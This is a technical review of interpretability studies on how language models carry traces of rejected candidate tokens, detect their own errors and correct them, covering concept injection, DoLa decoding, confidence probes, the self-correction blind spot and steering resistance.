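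Their identification test answers this objection better. They injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to pick it from a numbered list, shuffling the list between trials. A general tendency to say yes can't produce the right number. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice, which is 0 bits for random guessing and 3.17 bits for perfect identification. It rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits when they added the document, and reached 1.66 bits with the best prompt. With that prompt, the model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

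Later positions can therefore use concept-specific information in the cache that the text doesn't contain. It is less certain whether the model recognises this information as an intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel in which models couldn't reliably tell changes to their hidden states from matched changes to their input. The effect also depends on the model and the prompt. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report more stable detection across prompts, with no false positives. They attribute this largely to the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

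This result seems to conflict with the one from soft thinking, but information reaches later steps by a different route in each experiment. A blended embedding has to pass through every layer of a network trained to take a single token at each position. A change to the cache reaches attention heads already trained to read mixed information from earlier positions. Brauer and colleagues' filler-dot experiment, in which copying cached values changed later answers, also used the cache. The cache experiments are therefore the better guide to whether later steps use an ordinary runner-up.

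These results may overstate how much rejected candidates affect later steps. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues pushed 22 layers in the same direction at every token of two messages, whereas a runner-up such as "Italy" may be present in only a few layers at a single position, without being artificially strengthened. Their results do not establish how weak a trace can be and still affect later steps.

### Whether the model meant to say a word

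One experiment in Lindsey's study comes closer to an ordinary choice of token. The model reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind, but the researcher writes its reply for it (a prefill), using an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models usually reply that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with a vector for "bread" added to the hidden states before the prefill. The vector was the model's state just before answering "Tell me about bread", minus its average state for other words. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word much less often when the injected concept matched it. The effect was greatest when the vector was added slightly past the middle layer. Some replies included an invented reason for having thought of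 bread.

Two controls make this more convincing. Lindsey compared the matching concept with a random one, and also injected the matching concept after the prefill, in the user's question, which had no similar effect. A general bias toward the word "bread" would not explain why the position of the injection mattered.

The model may compare the written word with the prediction it had stored just before. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads might do this by using the written word as the query and the earlier prediction as the key. Alternatively, the model may recalculate how likely "bread" was from earlier states that now make the conversation seem to be about bread. Lindsey found that models could still transcribe the original sentence during such injections, so the vector didn't overwrite the text, but it may still have changed the topic the model inferred from it. Comparing the injection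 with a written mention of bread earlier in the conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

Under either explanation, the experiment concerns the word in the text, not the word it displaced. Suppose the model would have produced "frame" without the intervention. Lindsey added support for "bread" but didn't remove or alter "frame". To disown "bread", the model only has to detect that the word was unlikely, which doesn't require a record of what it would have produced instead.

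Models seem to register this kind of surprise in ordinary use. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five models each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model's next-token distributions had lower entropy on its own answers than on another model's. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this difference appeared in the version trained as an assistant but not in the pretrained one.

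They traced part of the effect to a representation of how unlikely the latest token had been under the model's earlier predictions. Changing this representation changed the entropy of the next prediction, so the model uses it. They also found a clear representation of the output entropy itself. A probe would have found both representations, but pushing the hidden states along the second one made almost no difference to the output.

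Since a token's embedding doesn't record its probability, a position that registers surprise must either use information left over from the earlier prediction or recompute that prediction. G. and Lindsey also found that models could detect when someone had prefilled their reply, but through a separate mechanism that operated only just before the model had to judge whether the text was its own.

Surprise depends on the whole earlier distribution but reduces it to a single number. If the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.04, the surprise when "Paris" appeared would be the same whether the most likely token had been "Rome" or "Madrid".

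## Signs inside the model that an answer is wrong

Whether a model's hidden states reveal an error is a separate question from whether they reveal the right answer. For example, a surprise signal after the model writes "Paris" would suggest that the word may be wrong, but it wouldn't identify "Rome" as the right answer. Researchers have looked for both kinds of information, first in how predictions change between layers and more recently in the hidden states just after an answer.

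### Comparing late layers with early ones

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is based on the idea that facts enter a prediction in the later layers. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle", a plausible answer, keeps about the same probability at every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the upper layers. A decoder that favours tokens whose probability rises through the layers would therefore choose "Olympia".

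At each decoding step, the method works as follows:

1. Apply the unembedding to several earlier layers, as the logit lens does. This gives a distribution q_j for each layer j, alongside the final distribution q_N.
2. Choose the earlier layer M whose distribution differs most from the final one. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
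3. Discard every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token by its change in log-probability, and apply softmax to the scores:

score(v) = log q_N(v) − log q_M(v)

With invented probabilities, the example looks like this:

| Token | Layer M | Final layer | Final ÷ layer M | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
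| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.80 |

Ordinary greedy decoding returns "Seattle", and DoLa returns "Olympia". Step 3 matters because even a very unlikely token can have a large ratio. A nonsense token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 would have a ratio of 100 and outrank both cities, but DoLa would discard it because 0.01 is below the cutoff, which is 0.05 here.

DoLa favours whichever plausible token gained most, whether or not it is correct. If late layers override a right answer, as they seem to in some of the experiments described earlier, DoLa makes the wrong answer more likely.

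Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four of the original LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In one multiple-choice version, DoLa raised the share of probability on true answers from 40.6 to 63.8 percent in the smallest model and from 46.9 to 64.6 percent in the largest. Accuracy at picking a single correct option rose from 25.6 to 32.2 percent in the smallest model but only from 30.8 to 31.1 percent in the largest. In the largest model, DoLa therefore shifted much probability towards true answers but barely changed how often the correct option ranked first.

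When the models wrote their own answers, the share that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the share of informative answers rose from 69.0 to 92.4 percent, but the share of true ones fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. TruthfulQA counts a refusal to answer as true, and refusals fell from 38.1 to 8.2 percent. This model improved on the combined measure because it answered more often, which doesn't require better access to facts.

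### DoLa on newer models

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports a later test in which DoLa still helped on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Accuracy on the single-option version rose from 31.5 to 36.8 percent in Gemma-7B and from 30.8 to 35.1 percent in Mistral-7B. Both models are only slightly newer than the original LLaMA.

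Results on Llama 3 models are weaker. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, compared ordinary greedy decoding with DoLa and with a method of their own. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores in percent were:

| Test | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions (exact match) | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
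| TruthfulQA, true answers | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA, informative answers | 42.0 | 66.5 | 85.2 |

DoLa hardly changed the two tests of factual recall, and on TruthfulQA it again gave more informative answers and fewer true ones.

Yu and colleagues traced the weakness to the early-layer distributions. Across 1,000 trivia questions, the distributions that DoLa selected had an average entropy of 11.75 nats, compared with 1.37 for the final layer. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is ln 128,000, or about 11.76. The early layer was therefore spreading its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. If q_M(v) is 1/V for every token, the score becomes

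score(v) = log q_N(v) + log V

and softmax removes the constant log V. What remains is the final distribution without its least likely tokens, so DoLa has almost nothing to contrast. The rule in step 2 helps cause this problem, because the layer that differs most from the final one is often a layer that the logit lens can't read. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa often selected the earliest layer available, and Sakai and colleagues saw the same tendency in LLaMA-7B.

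PruneCD gets its weaker prediction by running the model with a few layers removed, so the later layers still process the result. On average, 15.5 of this prediction's top 25 tokens also appeared in the full model's top 25, compared with 0.43 for the early-layer readout. Even so, PruneCD raised scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by less than one percentage point. Its large gains on TruthfulQA are less informative because Yu and colleagues chose which layers to remove by measuring the effect of removal on TruthfulQA questions.

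*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes other successors to DoLa, including one that extrapolates token probabilities beyond the last layer. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that DoLa is inconsistent in models that take sound as input and occasionally does worse than greedy decoding.

Confident errors matter most for this method because the final probabilities give a reader no warning of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted errors in which the model's average probability per token was at least 0.95. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa removed 8.3 percent of them while keeping 97.1 percent of right answers. They also tried 24 settings of layer contrast on Mistral and Qwen models, using 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers per model. Among the settings that kept at least 97 percent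 of the right answers, the best corrected only four more answers than it made wrong.

### The path of the hidden state

Low probability is the simplest sign of an error, but it has become less reliable. Huang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B made 38 confident errors on 22,267 factual questions before it was trained as an assistant and 596 afterward. Such errors became at least ten times as common in all five model pairs they compared. Some researchers therefore look for signs of error in how the hidden state changes from layer to layer before the model gives a confident answer.

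Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, built a detector of this kind:

1. At each layer, rank the vocabulary by logit, and take the top token and its closest competitors.
2. Subtract each competitor's vocabulary vector from the top token's. Across a few neighbouring layers, find the small set of directions that captures most of these differences.
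3. Project the hidden state onto those directions to get a short vector p_l at each layer l.
4. Measure how far and how sharply this vector moves from one layer to the next. The length of a step is

   s_l = ‖p_(l+1) − R p_l‖

   where R is a rotation that lines up the directions when they change between groups of layers.
5. Feed these measurements to a small neural network that predicts whether the answer is a hallucination, meaning that it makes unsupported claims.

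The detector was tested on five open models and four tasks, with another language model supplying the labels. Its AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.76 on question answering and from 0.52 to 0.58 on dialogue. Most of its warnings could be false even where it detected hallucinations fairly well. On general user requests, 13.1 percent of Llama 3's answers were hallucinations. The detector caught 28.0 percent of them, and only 28.7 percent of the answers it flagged were hallucinations.

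Jeong and colleagues also used the detector for repair. They returned to the token and layer with the highest error score, then regenerated the rest of the answer while shortening any unusually long step at that layer. The percentage of answers with hallucinations in question answering changed as follows:

| Model | Original | Plain regeneration | Random layer | Detector's layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
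| Llama 3 | 15.10 | 10.80 | 10.50 | 7.70 |
| Phi-3 | 12.65 | 8.30 | 7.77 | 6.55 |
| Gemma 2 | 14.90 | 14.00 | 12.65 | 12.34 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.25 | 12.40 | 13.40 | 10.95 |
| Mistral | 14.05 | 13.24 | 12.40 | 11.70 |

The layer the detector picked gave the best result in every model, so the choice of layer seems to matter. But in Llama 3, plain regeneration accounted for 4.3 of the 7.4 points of improvement, and in Gemma 2 the detector's layer beat a random one by only 0.3 points.

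The larger problem is that Jeong and colleagues tried the repair only on answers already labelled as hallucinations, where a second attempt can't raise the error count. In practice, the detector would have to select the answers to redo, and on Llama 3's general requests it would select more than two good answers for every bad one. The experiment doesn't measure how many of those good answers would still be good after a second attempt.

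The detector also cannot identify a better answer. The competing tokens determine which directions it measures, but its network receives only lengths, angles and similar summaries, so "Rome" and "Madrid" could produce the same measurements.

For confident answers, the timing of the winning token is even less informative. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer from which the winning token stayed in first place. In the 32-layer Mistral-7B-Instruct, this was layer 28.4 on average for wrong answers and 27.3 for right ones. In a 36-layer Qwen model, the average was 35.3 for both. As a detector of confident errors, this measure had an AUC of 0.61 in Mistral and 0.50 in Qwen. The entropy of the final distribution did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. Linear probes on single layers of two other versions of Mistral-7B reached about 0.74 to 0.81, so hidden states contain some sign of these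 errors that the logit-lens timing doesn't capture.

### Confidence that can disagree with the choice

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and writes the first. A confidence signal that repeats these probabilities must rate the written answer highest, because the model used them to choose it. Decision researchers call this *first-order* confidence. *Second-order* confidence comes from a partly independent evaluation, which might rate the second answer above the one the model wrote.

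If detecting an error means judging that an answer is probably wrong, a purely first-order system can do it when its probabilities are accurate, because a probability of 0.40 implies a 60 percent chance of error. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far when they argue, in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, that such a system can't detect its own errors. A second-order signal could also favour a replacement, which a first-order signal can't do.

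They compare the two with recall and recognition in human memory. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues found that models can recognise facts they almost never write, which fits this comparison.

#### The newline after the answer

Earlier work by Kumaran and others had found that models store a representation of confidence at the newline immediately after an answer. The new study asks whether this representation also helps models find and fix errors. Its main test used Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 questions from TriviaQA:

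1. The model answered each question by greedy decoding, without writing out any reasoning, and stated its confidence on a ten-point verbal scale.
2. In a new prompt, it read the question and its own answer, then a newline, then an instruction to say whether the answer was correct.
3. It then gave a second answer.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the newline after the answer can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later instruction to check the answer. If that hidden state contains an evaluation of the answer, the model began evaluating it before being asked to.

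The check happens in a new prompt, without the key-value cache from the original choice, so the newline signal must come from reading the question and answer as text. Rereading the question may bring back many of the same candidates, but the experiment can't show that the signal depends on anything left over from the first attempt.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answer to 79.2 percent on the second. When asked to check, it endorsed 98 percent of its right answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on the newline's hidden state at layer 30 of 62. They compared these with the best prediction from the model's behaviour, such as its stated confidence and the probability of its answer. The AUCs were:

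| Prediction | Behaviour | Newline probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model endorses its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Among wrong answers, the answer's log-probability barely helped predict the model's judgement of it, while stated confidence helped considerably. This is good evidence that the model's judgement doesn't just repeat the probabilities that produced the answer.

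The probe's score is weaker evidence that the model's judgement is accurate. It correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was right no better than log-probability did, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.76 respectively. The newline mostly predicts what the model will say about its answer, which is usually "yes" even when the answer is wrong.

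#### Changing the newline's state

To test cause, Kumaran and colleagues measured how well the model's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

The function z converts the shares of correct and wrong answers that the model endorses into standard deviations on a normal curve. The difference between the two values is d′, which is zero when the model endorses correct and wrong answers equally often. On 1,000 questions, d′ was 1.17. Replacing the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′ to 0.09, because it removed the information that identified the answer.

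They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89, or 74 percent of the way. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 brought it back completely. A probe could also predict the verdict from two later positions, one and nine tokens after the newline, but restoring them had no measurable effect on the verdict.

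The model doesn't depend on the newline alone. Replacing the newline's state with an average, while leaving the answer intact, hardly changed d′ at any layer. Replacing the last answer token's state at layer 27 reduced d′ to 0.82, and replacing both reduced it to 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping information, and the newline matters mainly when the last answer token's state has been replaced.

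These interventions measured whether the model accepted or rejected an answer. They didn't test whether the newline's state helps it find a replacement.

#### Predicting which errors the model can fix

Kumaran and colleagues argue from the last row of the table that the newline encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error, and that none of the model's outputs reveal this. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, however confident the model had been. The probe's AUC of 0.614 is better than chance but too low to guide many decisions. A classifier given only the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted whether second answers were right with an AUC of 0.585, though possibly on a different set of questions.

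Other tests gave higher figures. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.679 on changed wrong answers, compared with 0.575 from behaviour. When another model supplied the wrong answers for Gemma to check, the probe reached 0.81 to 0.86. But Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly on its own, and its replacements were right 83 to 89 percent of the time, so the probe may have been detecting questions that are easy for the model. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this in the main experiment by including how often the model answered each question correctly in 20 random attempts. The probe still raised the AUC for predicting second answers from 0.915 to 0.934.

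The highest figure, 0.862, comes from MNLI, a task in which the model labels the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kumaran and colleagues analysed only the pairs whose right label was "neutral", because the model rarely revised the others. In that subset, a revision succeeds only if the model's next answer is "neutral", so a probe could predict success by detecting the next answer, without any information about whether it is right.

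Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show what the hidden state at the newline contains. People can be sure they know a name they can't recall, and a hidden state might likewise indicate that a question is familiar without representing its answer. A more direct test would try to decode the second answer from the newline state, then swap that state between questions to see whether the second answer changes. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to act on this kind of signal when they interrupt themselves and backtrack, but the paper didn't test this.

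### A right digit that the model doesn't write

In arithmetic, researchers could decode part of the right answer as well as the error. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers, sums of three-digit numbers such as 327 + 471. They read the hidden state x at the equals sign, just before the answer, and trained probes to predict the answer's first digit from it.

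One probe treats the ten digits as points on a circle. It projects the hidden state onto two learned directions and converts the resulting angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w_1 · x, w_2 · x)

digit = 10θ / 2π

In the last layers, this probe and two others predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92 percent accuracy. When trained on the true sums instead, they predicted the correct digit with more than 90 percent accuracy. The model got half of the sums wrong, so even if all of a probe's failures were on those sums, it still found the correct digit in at least 80 percent of them. When the prediction of the model's digit differed from the prediction of the correct digit, the model was usually about to make a mistake.

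The probes probably didn't do the addition themselves, even though the hidden state also contains the numbers to be added. Sun and colleagues found that probes could read those numbers almost perfectly at layer 5 but could predict the sum well only much later. They favor the explanation that the model has partial, noisy information about the result and the probe filters out some of the noise. The right digit was therefore not necessarily a finished candidate that lost to the wrong one.

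They then applied an error detector, trained only on plain sums, to 685 steps from the model's solutions to word problems. It flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps, so 89 percent of its warnings were right. After each warning, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious", repeated the sum up to the equals sign and let the model try again.

The best messages fixed 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8 percent) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. A more forceful message fixed 16 errors and made one correct step wrong. The messages gave only a warning, without the digit that a probe could have decoded. The information that a probe could use to find the right digit therefore helped the model little, even after a message had told it where to look.

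### From a warning to a better answer

A sign that an answer is wrong is more useful when fewer alternatives remain. On a yes-or-no question, if "yes" is wrong, the answer is "no". With three possible labels, ruling one out leaves two. When the answer is a person's name, the sign rules out only one name among thousands, so the model needs some other way to find the right one.

The runner-up is the natural place to look. Huang and colleagues recorded how highly the right answer's first token ranked when the model was confidently wrong:

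| Model and questions | Ranked first | First or second | Top five | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 7.2% | 24.4% | 46.1% | 6 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 11.6% | 31.6% | 55.8% | 5 |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 1.9% | 10.0% | 20.9% | 42 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 1.6% | 12.6% | 28.1% | 16 |

TriviaQA asks mostly about well-known facts, while PopQA includes many obscure ones. The second column minus the first is how often the right token ranked second, which was 17 and 20 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 8 and 11 percent on PopQA. Even a perfect error detector that always switched to the second-ranked token would start the right answer in at most a fifth of these cases.

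The right token was also usually far behind, with a logit about 10 below the winner's on average. That gap means odds of roughly 22,000 to 1, so sampling seldom picks such tokens. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that the models had got confidently wrong, at a temperature of 0.7, about 6 to 7 percent were right.

A low rank for the right answer at the output doesn't rule out a trace of it elsewhere in the model. Huang and colleagues say their linear probes confirm that the hidden states don't retain the right answer, but those probes only classified answers as right or wrong. The results show that hidden states can contain a signal that a confident answer is wrong, but they don't establish whether the same states also contain the correct name.

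## When models correct what they have written

In 2023, Jie Huang and others found that language models rarely improved their own reasoning without outside help, and that trying often made it worse. The models answered a question, were asked to criticise their answer without any hint of what was wrong, and then revised it, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

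Reasoning models do much better. Developers train them with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning that end in a right answer, and along the way the models often write "Wait" and go back over a step. Silver and colleagues compared them with other models by planting errors in their solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After each model began a solution, a second model changed a number, an operation or a phrase in the first 100 tokens, and the first model continued from the altered text. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 96.4 percent of the problems without planted errors and 89.3 percent with them. Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, also solved 96.4 percent without them but only 43.1 percent with them.

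Going back over a step usually doesn't change the answer, though. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted the answers that three open reasoning models proposed before stopping. In 84 to 89 percent of attempts, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and proposed it five to nine times on average.

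Planted errors are useful for studying rejected candidates because researchers know which token each error replaced. The hidden state just before the error may still favour the replaced token, so the cache may hold a trace of it. But the model can often find the right value elsewhere. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, the altered solution calculated a worker's overtime pay at 1.5 times the regular rate. Llama-3.3-70B then wrote that the problem gives a rate of 1.2, and recalculated. It could make this correction by rereading the problem, without using any trace of the replaced token.

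### The self-correction blind spot

Models often miss errors in their own text that they would fix in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open models that had no reasoning training. Tsui put the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message. If A_own and A_user are the shares of right final answers in the two cases, then

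blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user

A model that recovers equally well in both cases scores 0, and one that never recovers from an error in its own reply scores 1. The average was 64.5 percent. Tsui also tried adding a single word after the error in the model's reply. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Condition | Trivial questions | GSM8K, planted errors | Harder mathematics, errors from real model solutions |
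|---|---|---|---|
| Error in own reply | 50 | 18 | 20 |
| Same, then "However" | 90 | 60 | 44 |
| Same, then "Wait" | 96 | 80 | 50 |
| Error in user's message | 91 | 88 | 62 |

A model that fixes an error in a user's message knows enough to fix the same error in its own reply, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why models make fewer corrections there. A missing trace of the right answer probably can't explain it either. Tsui didn't measure the predictions just before the "3", but the model should predict "2" at least as strongly in its own reply, where its task is to answer, as in a user's message.

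#### The role direction

To see what differs inside the model, Tsui took the hidden state at the last token of the error and averaged the difference between the two cases:

d = average of (h_own − h_user)

Subtracting this *conversational-role direction* while the model processes its own error moves the hidden state towards what it would be if a user had written the text. At layer 13 and three times the direction's normal strength, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GSM8K errors from 1.9 to 25.8 percent, while a random direction of the same length left it at 1.9 percent. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 19.0 to 31.4 percent. Both models still did far worse than when the error was in the user's message, where they reached 65.2 and 89.5 percent, so the direction explains only part of the blind spot at this strength. At five times the normal strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens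 an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user's message.

The direction is an average over many problems, so it can't supply the answer to any one of them. It makes the model more likely to attempt a correction, but the model still has to get the right answer from somewhere else.

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, but it seems to work differently, because it moved the hidden state along the role direction by less than a tenth of the direction's normal strength. Tsui suggests that models learn in pretraining that such words come before corrections. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains few examples of this. The median example in five common datasets had no correction words, while the medians in two datasets of text from reasoning models were 30 and 170. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the two reasoning datasets,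 the blind spot shrank by 76 percent. More than 98 percent of those examples came from outside mathematics, so the model had learned a general habit of revising.

Every item in this benchmark contains an error, so a model that doubted everything it wrote would also score well.

#### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui also collected errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to catch. But some of these successes may be lucky second attempts.

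A planted error usually replaces a token that the model ranked higher, whereas in a natural error the model often ranked the wrong token higher, and the right one may have been a weak candidate or not a candidate at all. Tests with planted errors are therefore likely to exaggerate how often models can correct themselves and how strong a trace of the right answer is available to them.

### Recovery from corrupted reasoning

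Reasoning models have a much smaller blind spot, and some recover without mentioning the error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors at the start of the reasoning that such models write before their final answer. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text gave 3 + 4 as 6. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output carried the 6 forward and ended its reasoning at $20. In its final answer, the model added 3 and 4 correctly and got the right total, $18.

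Three models of this kind, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, left an error in their reasoning uncorrected but still gave the right final answer on 55 to 78 percent of GSM8K problems. They corrected the error openly on less than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly on 42.7 percent and silently on 20.1 percent.

Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries hidden self-correction. They say the model detects the error without mentioning it, then corrects it in the final answer. But the model may have just redone the calculation without detecting the error. In the duck example, the final answer works through every step again.

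To separate these explanations, Phan and colleagues varied the set-up. The table shows how often, in percent, the final answer was right although the reasoning was wrong:

| Model | Standard | Reasoning ends at the error | Question hidden | Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 81 | 12 | 12 |
| R1, 8B | 55 | 67 | 41 | 32 |
| R1, 14B | 77 | 78 | 62 | 55 |
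| R1, 32B | 74 | 80 | 67 | 63 |

They argue that because the model recovers with the question hidden, it isn't just ignoring its reasoning and solving the problem from scratch. Hiding the question does rule out starting again from it, but the reasoning still contains "3 + 4 = 6", so the model can add 3 and 4 again. The recoveries also persisted when Phan and colleagues changed the names and numbers in the problems, so memorised answers don't explain them, but recalculation still could.

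A better test would block the final answer from attending to the 3 and the 4 while letting it attend to the equals sign, where the model presumably predicted 7 before it read 6. If the model still corrected itself, it might be using the trace of 7, or it might be using copies of the 3 and the 4 stored at other positions.

Silent recovery is rare when the errors are the model's own. Phan and colleagues report that, without planted errors, it happened in at most 1.9 percent of all problems, including the many where the reasoning was right. Among the GSM8K problems where the reasoning was wrong, their figures imply that the final answer was right 5 to 11 percent of the time. This is close to Tsui's range, although the two studies measured different things.

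#### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over each final answer and subtracted the average for normal runs from the average for recovered ones. The logit lens decoded the resulting *critique vector* into words such as "Wait", "however" and "Nope". Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent. On ordinary GSM8K problems, adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about five points but changed the other three models' accuracy by no more than one point.

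A probe could also distinguish recovered answers from unrecovered ones when both followed corrupted reasoning, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues take this as evidence of a hidden ability to detect errors. But the probe used hidden states from the final answer, where a recovered answer contains a corrected sum that contradicts the earlier reasoning and an unrecovered one usually repeats the mistake. The probe may therefore be detecting a correction the model has already written, which wouldn't show what caused it.

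### Resistance to steering

Researchers can also push a model off course without writing any of its text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. They asked a model to explain something and strengthened an unrelated feature at every token it wrote. When they strengthened a feature for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though with a stray reference to optics.

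Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this in 7.4 percent of responses, and in 3.8 percent the new attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1 percent of responses. In a control experiment without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a restart. These models wrote the wrong text first and then stated that they were correcting it, whereas self-repair within a single pass is not visible in the text.

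McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in the restarts by comparing answers paired with their own questions to the same answers paired with other questions. They picked out 26 features whose activity differed. Setting these to zero cut the share of responses with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while removing random features of similar strength had no such effect. Only about half of the 26 were more active when the answer didn't fit the question, so they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text. Three quarters of the restarts survived, so much of the mechanism must be outside these features.

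In the most important control, the same model read the off-topic text without any steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95 percent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Reading the off-topic words is therefore enough to trigger a restart. The model doesn't need to detect the steering or retain what it would otherwise have written.

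The text explains less of what happens after a restart. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when they started from nothing, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Perhaps the words of the correction are just a stronger reminder of the topic than ordinary text, or perhaps the act of correcting changes something inside the model. The experiment doesn't point to a particular rejected word in either case, and the model returns to the question, which is still in its context.

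### What starts a revision

If models need a push to start revising, reasoning training may teach them when to give it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that it builds partly on something already there. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it:

1. They collected 300 pieces of reasoning and had another model mark where backtracking began.
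2. They ran both models on this text and took the hidden states at layer 10, mostly from the start of the sentence before the backtracking.
3. For each model, they subtracted the average over all the text from the average at those positions.
4. They added the resulting direction to each model while it wrote.

The direction from the original model made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own direction did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and neither made the original model backtrack. Reasoning training therefore seems to have connected an existing direction to a new behaviour.

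The direction doesn't directly raise the logit of "Wait" or "But", so it must act through later layers. It is only part of the trigger, since it was active in much of the text and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Even random noise made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports several features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Some of these features lead the model to start again, and others lead it to double-check.

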